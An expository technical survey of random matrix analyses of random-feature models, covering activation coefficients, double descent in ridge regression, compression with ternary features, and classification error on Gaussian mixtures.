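A short calculation gives the coefficients. For two fixed inputs, w·xᵢ and w·xⱼ are jointly Gaussian, with variances near τ and a small covariance c = xᵢ·xⱼ/d. Differentiating E[σ(w·xᵢ)σ(w·xⱼ)] with respect to c replaces both copies of σ by σ′, and differentiating again replaces them by σ″. At c = 0 the projections are independent, so the expansion is

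constant + (E[σ′(√τG)])²c + ½(E[σ″(√τG)])²c².

The average of c² over the noise is tr(CₐC_b)/d². In addition, a change of ψ in the variance of w·x changes the mean of σ by ½E[σ″]ψ, so the two lengths together contribute ¼(E[σ″])²ψᵢψⱼ. Matching terms gives

d₁ = (E[σ′(√τG)])², d₂ = ¼(E[σ″(√τG)])²,

and d₀ is the variance that remains on the diagonal, Var σ(√τG) − τd₁. For τ = 1, d₁ is the linear weight μ₁² and d₀ is the nonlinear weight μ⋆².

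Liao and Couillet worked from the explicit kernel of each activation, noticed a common pattern and stated their theorem only for the functions on their list. Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021) derived the general formulas in *Random matrices in service of ML footprint*.

| Activation σ(t) | d₁ | d₂ | d₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| step, 1 for t > 0 | 1/(2πτ) | 0 | 1/4 − 1/(2π) |
| sign(t) | 2/(πτ) | 0 | 1 − 2/π |
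| sin(t) | e^(−τ) | 0 | 1/2 − e^(−2τ)/2 − τe^(−τ) |
| erf(t) | 4/(π(2τ + 1)) | 0 | (2/π)(arcsin r − r), r = 2τ/(2τ + 1) |
| \|t\| | 0 | 1/(2πτ) | (1 − 2/π)τ |
| cos(t) | 0 | e^(−τ)/4 | 1/2 + e^(−2τ)/2 − e^(−τ) |
| exp(−t²/2) | 0 | 1/(4(τ + 1)³) | 1/√(2τ + 1) − 1/(τ + 1) |
| ReLU | 1/4 | 1/(8πτ) | (1/4 − 1/(2π))τ |
| leaky ReLU, a·max(t, 0) + b·max(−t, 0) | (a − b)²/4 | (a + b)²/(8πτ) | (π − 2)(a + b)²τ/(4π) |
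| a₂t² + a₁t + a₀ | a₁² | a₂² | 2a₂²τ² |

The general formulas reproduce these entries. For ReLU, σ′ is a step function with average 1/2, so d₁ = 1/4. σ″ is a unit spike at zero, so its average is the density of √τG at zero, 1/√(2πτ), and a quarter of the square of that is d₂ = 1/(8πτ). For erf, σ′(t) = (2/√π)exp(−t²) has average 2/√(π(2τ + 1)), whose square is the tabulated d₁, while σ″ is odd and averages to zero. For cosine, σ′ averages to zero and σ″ to −e^(−τ/2), so d₂ = e^(−τ)/4. The original table has arccos instead of arcsin in the d₀ of erf, but only arcsin matches the value of 0.040 given by direct integration at τ = 1.

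### Three kinds of activation

Liao and Couillet sort the activations into three classes:

- Mean-oriented activations have d₂ = 0, so their kernel contains the class means but not the covariances. They include erf, sign, sine, the step function and the identity.
- Covariance-oriented activations have d₁ = 0 and lose the means. Examples are |t|, cosine and exp(−t²/2).
- Balanced activations, such as ReLU, have both coefficients positive.

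Symmetry explains the first two classes, because E[σ″] = 0 for an odd function plus a constant and E[σ′] = 0 for an even function.

Only d₁ helps on the two-class mixture, because the covariances are equal. With ReLU, n = d and ‖μ‖ = 2, the bulk eigenvalues of K∞ range from about 0.09 to 1.09, and the isolated eigenvalue is about 1.65. The corresponding values for the linear Gram matrix are 0, 4 and 6.25, and multiplying them by 0.25 and adding 0.091 gives those of K∞. At infinite width, the nonlinearity therefore adds regularisation but no information about the classes.

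Both coefficients are squares, so they cannot have the wrong sign, the problem that made some polynomial kernels fail. But random features offer less freedom, because d₂ multiplies both random lengths and covariance shape, while a general kernel can weight them separately. Liao and Couillet conclude that no choice of activation removes the noise terms while keeping the information.

Varying the coefficients a and b moves the leaky ReLU continuously between the classes. Setting a = b = 1 gives |t| and removes information about the means, while a = 1 and b = −1 gives the identity and removes information about the covariances. (The paper's prose swaps these two cases, but its table is correct.) Liao and Couillet simulated four Gaussian groups formed from two means and two covariances, with d = 512 and n = 256. The two leading eigenvectors of K∞ separated all four groups with ReLU, but only two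 with |t| or the identity.

### Clustering digits and brain recordings

Liao and Couillet then tested the classification of activations on real data by spectral clustering. They drew N = 32 random features, took the two leading eigenvectors of the centred matrix K and grouped the samples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They used labels only to score the groups, so the accuracies measure unsupervised clustering rather than the test error of a trained classifier.

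One task was to separate the MNIST digits 6 and 8. The other was to separate electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of healthy volunteers from those of patients with epilepsy, using University of Bonn data with d = 100. The size of the means, measured by the norm of their inner-product matrix, was 172.4 for the digits and 1.2 for the EEG data. The corresponding measure for the covariances was 86.0 for the digits and 182.7 for the EEG data. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs with 128 samples.

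| Activation | MNIST, 6 against 8 | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 87.3% | 69.6% |
| sin | 87.5% | 68.2% |
| erf | 86.6% | 67.7% |
| sign | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| \|t\| | 57.8% | 99.5% |
| cos | 57.7% | 99.4% |
| exp(−t²/2) | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| ReLU | 82.3% | 91.0% |

The results match the prediction, even though the theorem concerns K∞ and these experiments used only one feature for every four samples. On the digits, the even functions did barely better than guessing. Random groups of this size would score about 53.5% if, as is usual, the score counts the better of the two ways to match groups to classes. The digits' covariance measure of 86.0 includes variance that both digits share, so it overstates the difference between them and may make higher scores seem likely.

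The identity did as well as any nonlinear function on the digits. ReLU was not the best choice on either task but did not fail badly on either, and Liao and Couillet recommend it as a compromise when the user does not know how the classes differ. The two datasets are extreme cases, chosen to represent classes that differ mainly in their means or mainly in their covariances. The results on them confirm the direction of the effect but give little information about data where both differences are moderate.

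### The distribution of the weights

So far the weights have been Gaussian. Louart and colleagues found a counterexample to the later claim by Tiomoko Ali and colleagues that K∞ has the same limit for any independent weights with mean zero, the right variance and a bounded fourth moment.

The experiment used two classes with mean zero. In one, the first half of the coordinates had variance 1 and the second half variance 4, and in the other the halves were reversed. The activation was 1 − t²/2, with N = 512, n = 1024 and d = 256. The mean squared test error fell below 1, the error of always predicting zero, with Gaussian weights but stayed above 1 with weights of ±1. Heavy-tailed weights from a Student distribution with seven degrees of freedom gave a much lower error than Gaussian ones.

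The exact kernel for a quadratic activation explains all three results. Let m₄ be the fourth moment of a weight after scaling to unit variance, and let the weights be symmetric about zero. The part of the kernel that can distinguish these classes is proportional to

2(xᵢ·xⱼ)² + (m₄ − 3) Σₗ xᵢₗ²xⱼₗ²,

where l runs over the coordinates. For covariances that are diagonal, as here, the two sums have the same average, so the class signal is proportional to m₄ − 1. This is 2 for Gaussian weights, 0 for ±1 weights and 4 for the Student weights. Put differently, the square of a ±1 weight is always 1, so (w·x)² contains the individual squares xₗ² only through their total, and the two classes have the same total variance.

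This contradicts the general claim of Tiomoko Ali and colleagues, because the second sum is as large as the covariance term they keep. Their check compared Gaussian and Student weights on classes that differ in mean and total variance, where the second sum is negligible. The weight distribution seems not to matter for differences in mean or total variance, but it can matter a great deal when the covariances differ in shape.

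### Features with three values

If only d₁ and d₂ matter, a simple activation can replace one that takes more computation. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues use an activation that equals −1 below a threshold s₋, +1 above a threshold s₊ and 0 in between, and choose the thresholds to match the d₁ and d₂ of the original activation. A fraction ε of the weights is zero, and the rest are ±1/√(1 − ε). Apart from this common scale, computing the features needs additions but no multiplications.

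The formulas above give thresholds of about 0.54 and 1.38 for imitating ReLU at τ = 1. These thresholds reproduce d₁ = 0.25 and d₂ = 0.040, but raise d₀ from 0.091 to about 0.15. At infinite width, lowering the ridge parameter by the increase in d₀ compensates for this, provided the parameter is large enough. At finite width, the larger nonlinear part also makes the features noisier, so the match is no longer exact.

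Tiomoko Ali and colleagues tested ridge regression on the MNIST digits 7 and 9, with 50,000 features, 1,024 samples and 90% of the weights set to zero. The test error was practically the same as with random Fourier features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel using cosines and sines of random projections. In logistic regression on the Cov-Type dataset, their features matched an 8-bit compression of random Fourier features with an eighth of the memory.

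The conflict over the weight distribution matters for this method because its weights have fourth moment m₄ = 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of weights that are zero. This equals the Gaussian value of 3 only when ε = 2/3. When ε = 0, the weights are the ±1 weights of the counterexample.

### Kernels of deep networks

Gu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to fully connected networks with any number of layers. They study the conjugate kernel and the neural tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width. A layer's conjugate kernel is the average inner product of its outputs over random weights. For one hidden layer, this is K∞. The neural tangent kernel is the fixed kernel that describes lazy training of all the layers.

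On a Gaussian mixture, both have the same form as before: a multiple of the linear Gram matrix, covariance terms and a multiple of the identity. Only the coefficients depend on depth. For activations with mean zero, the linear coefficient αₗ of the conjugate kernel at layer l follows

αₗ = (E[σₗ′])² αₗ₋₁, with α₀ = 1,

where the average is over a Gaussian with the variance of the previous layer's outputs. Covariance information can enter at every layer through E[σₗ″], and from the second layer on, the terms for random lengths and for covariance shape have separate weights.

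Each layer thus weakens the linear part. If one centres ReLU and rescales its output to unit variance, the linear part makes up 73% of the conjugate kernel after one layer, 39% after three and 5% after ten. Most of the rest is a multiple of the identity matrix, under which each input is similar only to itself. The linear coefficient of the neural tangent kernel decays more slowly, because after l layers with the same rescaled activation it is l + 1 times that of the conjugate kernel.

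If a single layer has E[σ′] = 0, the linear coefficient of both kernels is zero from that layer on. Neither adding layers on top of |t| nor lazy training of the whole network can therefore recover the class means. If every layer has E[σ″] = 0, as with erf, the covariances do not enter either kernel at any depth. On the two-class mixture, a deep kernel contains no class information beyond that in the linear Gram matrix.

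Gu and colleagues compared the conjugate kernel with its approximation for a network with three hidden ReLU layers, on Gaussian data with d = 2000 and n = 8000. The operator norm of the difference was 0.15. For MNIST digits and a slightly different network it was 6.86, although the leading eigenvector and the histogram of eigenvalues still matched closely. The 2022 NeurIPS version of the paper contains an algebraic error in the coefficients of the neural tangent kernel, and the 2024 version corrects this error.

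### "Lossless" compression

The compression scheme matches coefficients one layer at a time. It estimates the variance of the inputs from the data and computes the coefficients of the original network's first layer. It then solves for the thresholds and height of a piecewise constant activation with the same coefficients, and moves on to the next layer. The last layer uses a step function with enough extra parameters to match the overall variance too. Finally, the scheme draws new random weights with values 0 and ±1/√(1 − ε).

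"Lossless" refers to the kernel in the limit of infinite width and high dimension, and does not guarantee the accuracy of a finite network. The scheme draws new random weights, so it replaces an untrained network and does not preserve anything learned in training. In the experiments, a trainable layer on top of the network did the classification.

Gu and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers on all ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The inputs for CIFAR10 were the outputs of the 16th convolutional layer of VGG19, an image-recognition network. The compressed networks needed up to 1,000 times less memory, with up to 90% of the weights set to zero, and lost little accuracy. At equal memory, they were more accurate than networks compressed by the common method of removing the smallest weights. Networks with compressed weights and full-precision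 activations came even closer to the original accuracy.

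## Exact error curves for random-feature regression, 2018 to 2026

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training samples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that such networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random. The same networks predict well when trained on real labels, although according to classical statistics a model flexible enough to fit noise should predict badly.

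Kernel methods pose the same puzzle and are easier to analyse. In *Just Interpolate*, Tengyuan Liang and Alexander Rakhlin (2018) studied kernel regression with no ridge penalty, which fits the training labels exactly. They proved an upper bound on its test error and attributed its good predictions to high dimension, favourable eigenvalues of the data and the curvature of the kernel function f. The curvature enters through El Karoui's diagonal correction, f(1) − f(0) − f′(0), which is the gap at 1 between f and its tangent line at 0. This gap is zero when f is linear and positive when f is strictly convex, so a strictly convex kernel with no ridge penalty behaves like a linear kernel with a positive one.

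In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described and named double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Mei and Montanari calculated the whole error curve for random-feature ridge regression, including its shape, which an upper bound does not give.

### The regression problem

The inputs in this calculation do not come from a Gaussian mixture. Each x is uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, there are no classes, and the target is a number,

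y = β·x + nonlinear part + label noise,

up to a constant. The weight vectors are uniform on a sphere too, here with length 1. For the theorem, the nonlinear part is a random function with no linear component, although simulations suggest that fixed functions behave in the same way. Below, ‖β‖² = 1, so the nonlinear part and the label noise together have variance 1/ρ. The test error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the noiseless target, and always predicting the average gives an error of 1 when the target is linear.

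Earlier exact results covered least squares on the raw inputs, where the number of parameters N is tied to the input dimension d. In that setting, some ridge penalty always helps, and the lowest error occurs below the interpolation threshold unless the model is misspecified in a special way. Random features let N vary independently of d, and neither conclusion then holds in general.

### A noisy linear model with the same error

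Gaussian equivalence explains most of what follows, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Take two features with weight vectors w and w′, and let c = w·w′. Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials Heₖ, which are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution, gives

E[σ(w·x)σ(w′·x)] ≈ μ₀² + μ₁²c + μ₂²c²/2 + μ₃²c³/6 + …,

where μₖ = E[Heₖ(G)σ(G)]. If the two features are the same, c = 1 and the terms from c² onwards add up to μ⋆². If they are different, c is of order 1/√d and these terms are only of order 1/d. The nonlinear remainders of the features thus each have variance μ⋆² but hardly any correlation with one another, or with x. This suggests replacing them with independent noise:

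σ(wᵢ·x) → μ₀ + μ₁wᵢ·x + μ⋆zᵢ.

In reality the remainder is a fixed function of x and contains no noise at all. Mei and Montanari nevertheless proved that ridge regression has the same limiting test error with either set of features when the target is linear. (Proofs for other losses and inputs came later.)

A model built on the substitute features can only output a linear function of x plus noise, so it cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target. A general quadratic function has about d²/2 coefficients, far too many to estimate from a number of samples proportional to d. The nonlinear part therefore acts as label noise during training, and its variance remains in the test error at any width. Mei and Montanari checked this with d = 100 and n = 300 on three targets: x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. The added quadratic terms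 also have variance 0.5, and the three error curves were very close.

### The error formula

The test error depends on the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as well as its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue formula of Pennington and Worah is not enough. Mei and Montanari place the n × N feature matrix and its transpose in the corners of a larger square matrix and express the error through derivatives of that matrix's log-determinant. Removing one feature or one sample at a time leads to two equations. With ψ₁ = N/d, ψ₂ = n/d and ζ = μ₁/μ⋆, they are

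ν₁ = ψ₁ / (−ξ − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

ν₂ = ψ₂ / (−ξ − ν₁ − ζ²ν₁/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)).

(The paper also defines ζ as μ₁²/μ⋆² in places, but the equations need μ₁/μ⋆.) Here ν₁ and ν₂ are resolvent traces over the features and the samples, and ξ = i√(ψ₁λ)/μ⋆, with λ scaled as in the earlier ridge formula. The original text then writes the error as a ratio of polynomials of degree five in ν₁ν₂. It becomes much shorter with

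u = −ν₁ν₂, r = ζ²u/(1 + ζ²u) and t = r + u.

At this ξ, u is positive, and the two equations reduce to one,

(ψ₁ − t)(ψ₂ − t) = ψ₁λu/μ⋆²,

which has exactly one solution with t below both ψ₁ and ψ₂. The test error is B + V/ρ plus the variance of the nonlinear part, where

B = ψ₂(1 − r)(ψ₁(1 − r) + ru)/D,

V = (t² + r²(ψ₁ − 2t))/D,

D = ψ₁ψ₂ − t² − r²(ψ₁ + ψ₂ − 2t).

r is the average share of β that the model recovers. The product td is the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, a standard measure of a ridge model's effective number of parameters. V is the variance from label noise of unit size, and B is the squared error that would remain without noise.

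### Why the error peaks at N = n

As λ goes to zero, t rises to the smaller of N/d and n/d. The formulas then simplify further. For N > n,

B = B∞ + (1 − r)·n/(N − n) and V = V∞ + n/(N − n),

where B∞ and V∞ are the values at very large width. For N < n,

B = (1 − r)·n/(n − N) and V = N/(n − N).

These quantities all diverge at N = n. The fraction n/(N − n) is the limit of δ found earlier from the equation of Louart and colleagues, so the correction that shrinks the kernel also produces the peak.

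Near the threshold N = n, the feature matrix is almost square and has some very small singular values. An exact fit then requires very large output weights in those directions, which distort the predictions for new inputs. In simulations by Mei and Montanari, the penalty term N‖a‖²/d increased up to the threshold and decreased beyond it. Here a is the vector of output weights, and the model's output is the sum of the features weighted by a, with no further scaling. By this measure, the model becomes simpler as it gains parameters past the threshold.

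The peak occurs even without label noise, because B diverges as well as the variance. In least squares on the raw inputs, only the variance peaks. The formula for N < n shows that B diverges because N features can express only a share r of a linear target, even with unlimited data, and the missing share 1 − r disturbs the fit as noise would. With ReLU, n/d = 3 and no noise, the error is 1.48 at N = 1.1n, 0.17 at N = 2n and 0.028 at very large width. Calling B a "bias" may be misleading, because it averages only over the label noise and still includes the randomness of the inputs and the first layer.

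These formulas take λ to zero after the dimensions go to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the exact interpolator has the same error, but do not prove it.

### Width and ridge

Mei and Montanari plot two cases with ReLU features, a linear target and n/d = 10, one with low noise (ρ = 5) and one with high noise (ρ = 1/5). The formulas give the following test errors.

| N/n | ρ = 5, vanishing ridge | ρ = 5, best ridge | ρ = 1/5, vanishing ridge | ρ = 1/5, best ridge |
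|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 5.16 | 0.46 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.088 | infinite | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.060 | 5.55 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| very large | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

With a vanishing ridge and little noise, the error first falls to a minimum of about 0.29 near N = 0.3n. It returns to that level at about N = 1.9n and then falls far below it. With a lot of noise, the second descent is much less useful. Above the threshold, the model then needs more than eleven features per sample to do better than a constant prediction.

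The best ridge removes the peak because a positive ridge keeps the small singular values from producing huge weights. The error then falls steadily with width. This decline is a numerical finding, but for a vanishing ridge Mei and Montanari proved that both B and V decrease with N above the threshold.

In both cases the lowest error occurs at very large width. Extra features average out the randomness of the first layer, which is the source of the n/(N − n) terms. What remains in the end is the linearised kernel matrix described earlier, so random-feature regression becomes ridge regression on the raw inputs with ridge parameter

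κ = (λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁².

The share r solves κr = (1 − r)(n/d − r), and the error for a linear target is

((1 − r)² + r²d/(ρn)) / (1 − r²d/n).

The self-induced regularisation μ⋆² remains even at λ = 0, which is why a wide model can fit every label and still predict well.

Minimising the error over κ gives κ = 1/ρ: the noisier the labels, the larger the ridge should be. The best explicit ridge is therefore

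λ = μ₁²/ρ − μ⋆²,

or zero if this is negative. It is negative when ρ exceeds a critical value ρ⋆. Mei and Montanari give this value as

ρ⋆ = (ω² − ω)/((1 − n/d)ω + n/d), with ω = −r/(1 − r) at λ = 0.

Substituting the equation for r cancels n/d and gives ρ⋆ = ζ² = μ₁²/μ⋆². (Their formal statement swaps the cases above and below ρ⋆.) The critical value is 2.75 for ReLU and about 10.6 for erf, which is closer to linear and so provides less implicit regularisation. At ρ = 5, a vanishing ridge is best for a very wide ReLU model but not for a very wide erf model. At ρ = 1/5, the best ridge for ReLU is λ = 1.16. The threshold applies only to very wide models, and in the table a positive ridge still helps at N = 10n when ρ = 5.

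A vanishing ridge can be best because the activation already provides the optimal amount of regularisation, or slightly more. At ρ = 5, ridge regression on the raw inputs with κ = 1/5 has an error of 0.0217, compared with 0.0220 for the wide ReLU model. Very wide models are the best random-feature models here, but they never beat a well-tuned linear model with only d weights.

### Random Fourier features

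Random Fourier features use both the cosine and the sine of each random projection, so N weight vectors give 2N features and the interpolation threshold moves to 2N = n. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, derived the training and test errors without assuming Gaussian inputs or a linear target.

Their result extends the equation of Louart and colleagues to two activations. The Gaussian kernel matrix is the sum of a cosine part K_cos and a sine part K_sin. At finite width, the matrix that replaces the resolvent is

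Q = ((N/n)(K_cos/(1 + δ_cos) + K_sin/(1 + δ_sin)) + λI)⁻¹,

where δ_cos = tr(K_cos Q)/n and δ_sin = tr(K_sin Q)/n. The two parts shrink by different factors, so a finite number of features distorts the Gaussian kernel as well as weakening it. As λ goes to zero, both corrections grow like 1/λ if 2N < n and stay finite if 2N > n. Between these phases, the test error has a peak that becomes singular as the ridge vanishes.

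Liao and colleagues tested the formulas on the MNIST digits 3 and 7 with n = 1000. The Gaussian kernel predicted the training error poorly, especially for N < n, while the corrected formula matched the measurements almost perfectly between N = 250 and N = 2000. The formula for the test error also followed the measured peak. It applies to several classes and to any inputs that are sufficiently smooth transformations of Gaussian vectors, including the two-class mixture. On that mixture, the cosine features act only as regularisation and noise because they are even.

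### Mixtures of activations

Giving each hidden unit its own random bias b also produces a mixture of activations, since σ(t + b) is a different function of t for each b. Adlam, Levinson and Pennington (2021), in *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions*, solved ridge regression for any such mixture. As with sines and cosines, each activation has its own correction factor 1 + δ, which depends on that activation's linear and nonlinear weights and on two resolvent traces that all the units share. The predicted eigenvalue histograms matched simulations on MNIST and CIFAR10 images.

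For a linear target, they found that a mixture of activations can have lower training and test errors than the best single activation. In one experiment, they combined purely linear units with units whose linear weight is zero, using d = 192, N = n = 384 and noisy linear targets.

The noisy linear substitute probably explains this advantage. With a single nonlinear activation, every feature mixes information about x with its own noise. In the combined model, the linear units carry information about x without this noise, and the other units provide the capacity to fit what remains. The advantage should disappear at very large width, where the correction factors all tend to 1 and only the average weights matter, because a single activation can match those averages.

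### Rules and facts

The two weights can also be interpreted as governing how well a model learns a general rule (μ₁) and how well it stores exceptions (μ⋆). Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, use Gaussian inputs without classes. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows a rule, the sign of a fixed linear function of x. The remaining labels are random and represent facts that the model should remember. The training data do not mark which labels are random. To score well, the model must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the random training labels.

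The random labels are noise to the learner. The setup differs from ordinary regression with noise in its second score, which improves when the model fits these labels.

Farné and colleagues derive their formulas with the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous. For square loss at very large width, they find that the best ridge for learning the rule is

λ = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²,

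or zero if this is negative. This is the earlier formula λ = μ₁²/ρ − μ⋆² in another form. The labels have variance 1, and their linear part has variance (2/π)(1 − ε)², so the bracket equals 1/ρ. Even with no random labels ρ is only 1.75, because the sign function itself is far from linear.

With square loss, a model can combine perfect recall of the facts with the lowest possible error on the rule only when ζ² = ρ. Any wide model with μ⋆ > 0 recalls every fact as the ridge penalty goes to zero. If ζ² > ρ, however, the penalty that minimises error on the rule is positive, and the model then fails to recall some facts. If ζ² < ρ, the activation regularises too strongly, so the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could.

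With ε = 0.1 and n/d = 2.2, ρ is 1.06, and the lowest error on the rule is 20.8% for square loss and 20.1% for the best possible method. The formulas give the following figures for very wide models.

| Activation | Facts forgotten at the best ridge for the rule | Error on the rule with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.3% | 21.2% |
| erf | 17% | 22.1% |

A linear model at its best ridge penalty fails to recall 24% of the facts, whereas the ReLU model can recall all of them with very little loss of accuracy on the rule. The trade-off is similar with the hinge loss of support vector machines, but in that case no kernel achieves both the best recall and the best accuracy on the rule.

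These models remain less accurate than the best possible method even with more data. With square loss, their error on the rule falls like (n/d)^(−1/2) for any kernel or ridge penalty, while the best achievable error falls like (n/d)⁻¹.

Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR10, in which the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were randomly labelled cars. A Gaussian kernel showed the same trade-off. They also trained convolutional networks, froze all layers except the last and refitted that layer with different ridge parameters. With the ridge parameter that gave the lowest test error, a trained four-layer network still reproduced every random label. Training the earlier layers can therefore remove the trade-off that the formulas describe for fixed features, at least on this task.

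### Learning before memorising in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They are trained on many noisy copies of each image, and may start to reproduce the training images if training continues for long enough. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, use the kernel matrix of lazy training to explain why this takes so long.

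Suppose that the model sees k noisy copies of each of n images, and that the kernel has the form f(x·x′/d). Two copies of the same image are not nearly orthogonal. Their normalised inner product tends to a positive number a, so the linear approximation of the kernel needs an extra correction for such pairs,

f(a) − f(0) − af′(0).

This is the curvature term of Liang and Rakhlin, but it now connects all copies of an image as well as acting on the diagonal. The kernel matrix therefore has two groups of eigenvalues that matter for prediction. The larger ones come from its linear part, are of order nk/d and describe the overall structure of the data. The smaller ones, which exist only when k > 1, are of order k and do not grow with n. Their eigenvectors capture the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image.

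Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. Memorisation therefore takes on the order of n/d times as long as learning the general structure, and stopping early can prevent it. If training runs to the end, the model has a systematic error that adding more images does not remove. With the best stopping time, this error shrinks as n grows.

Urfin and colleagues tested this on small greyscale photographs of faces, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They kept only the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and varied how many they kept. The model began to generate plausible new faces at a number that hardly depended on n, but began to copy training images at a number that grew in proportion to n. The theory was wrong about one detail, the size of the group of large eigenvalues, which was about n instead of the predicted d, probably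 because natural images vary strongly in only a few directions.

The two groups also appeared in a finite-width network whose first layers changed during training on 256 images. Without regularisation, about half of the images it generated after 10,000 steps were copies. A penalty just large enough to suppress the smaller eigenvalues prevented any copies over the same period without increasing the test error.

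## The error on two Gaussian classes as width, sample size and signal vary, 2019 to 2021

Mei and Montanari's error curves are for inputs without classes, and Liao and Couillet's kernel formula assumes heavy regularisation and infinite width. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups derived formulas for the error of linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures with any amount of regularisation. These formulas also cover random features once the mean and covariance of the features in each class are known.

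### Least squares with a weak or strong ridge

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, derived the error of a linear classifier trained with any convex loss and a ridge penalty. In their notation the noise has variance Δ and the class centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, so s = 1/Δ. For the square loss and classes of equal size, their solution simplifies to

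error = Q(√(1 − p²/(nd)) · s/√(s + d/n)).

Here p is the effective number of parameters, the trace of XᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs. As λ grows from zero, p falls from the smaller of n and d towards zero. The factor s/√(s + d/n) comes from simply averaging the labelled inputs, so the square root in front of it is the reduction caused by regularising too little.

As the ridge penalty goes to zero, this factor becomes √(1 − d/n) for n > d and √(1 − n/d) for n < d. The table gives the errors for s = 4. It also includes the maximum-margin classifier. When a plane can separate the training classes, logistic regression converges to this classifier as its ridge penalty goes to zero.

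| n/d | Least squares, vanishing ridge | Maximum margin | Strong ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

With a vanishing ridge, more data can increase the error of least squares. The error reaches a minimum of 10.8% at n = 0.31d, rises to 50% at n = d, which is no better than random guessing, and returns to 10.8% only at n = 1.77d. The peak at n = d is the same one seen in random-feature regression, with d weights instead of N.

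A strong ridge penalty removes the peak and gives the lowest error at every sample size. Least squares rescales each direction according to the variance of the training inputs in that direction. The noise in this mixture has the same variance in every direction, so apart from the direction of μ, any differences in variance in the training sample are due to chance. A strong ridge penalty suppresses this rescaling and leaves only the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels, which attains the lower bound of Lelarge and Miolane.

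The choice of loss hardly matters in this limit, because a strong ridge penalty keeps the weights so small that only the slope of the loss at zero affects their direction. This slope is the same for every training point. Mignacco and colleagues showed that any loss with a finite second derivative at zero then reaches the lower bound.

### Classes of unequal size

This advantage depends on exact balance between the classes. Mignacco and colleagues include an intercept that the ridge does not penalise. When the classes are unequal, increasing the ridge shrinks the weights to zero but not the intercept, so the classifier assigns every input to the larger class. The best ridge is therefore finite, and in their calculations neither the square loss nor the logistic loss reaches the lowest possible error.

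The simple average still does, if one chooses its threshold well. It relies on the two centres being opposite each other, so inputs from both classes help to estimate the same vector μ. A model with a fitted intercept has to estimate the difference between the centres without this information, which is why imbalance reduced the effective sample size to 4p₊p₋n for the kernel classifier.

A random training set almost never has exactly equal numbers of examples from each class. Even in simulations with d = 10,000 and equally likely classes, the error rose again when the ridge became extremely large. In practice, a strong ridge should be large but finite, or the features should be centred and the threshold set separately.

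### What unlabelled inputs can add

Lelarge and Miolane also calculated the lowest possible error when only some of the training inputs have labels. Setting the derivative of their objective function to zero gives a simple reading of the result. The error is Q(√(qs)), where

q = s/(s + d/n′), n′ = n_labelled + T · n_unlabelled, T = E[tanh(qs + √(qs)G)],

and G is a standard Gaussian variable. Each unlabelled input is thus worth T labelled ones, and T is close to 1 when the classes are easy to tell apart.

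Suppose n = 2d and one input in ten has a label. For s = 4, T is about 0.91, and the unlabelled inputs reduce the lowest possible error from 9.1% to 3.0%, almost as low as if every input were labelled. For s = 0.5, T is only 0.06, and the unlabelled inputs reduce the error from 41.6% to 39.7%, whereas labelling every input would reduce it to 30.9%. Lelarge and Miolane conclude that only a narrow range of conditions makes it clearly better to combine labelled and unlabelled data than to use the labelled data alone or to use no labels.

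*Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised multitask learning on Gaussian mixture* (2023) extended the calculation to several related tasks, and *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling* (Léger, 2024) extended it to uncertain labels.

### Logistic loss and separable data

Unlike least squares, logistic regression without a penalty does not have its threshold at n = d. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, studied the limit of gradient descent on the logistic loss. If no plane through the origin separates the training classes, gradient descent converges to the maximum-likelihood solution. If one does, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier.

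In the proportional limit, the training classes are separable exactly when n/d is below

max over t of (1 − t²)/E[max(G − t‖μ‖, 0)²], with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

For ‖μ‖ = 0 this gives 2, Thomas Cover's classical result for random labels. The threshold rises to 3.7 for ‖μ‖ = 1 and 20.7 for ‖μ‖ = 2. The classes in the running example overlap, yet a plane can separate the training data perfectly until there are more than 20 samples per dimension.

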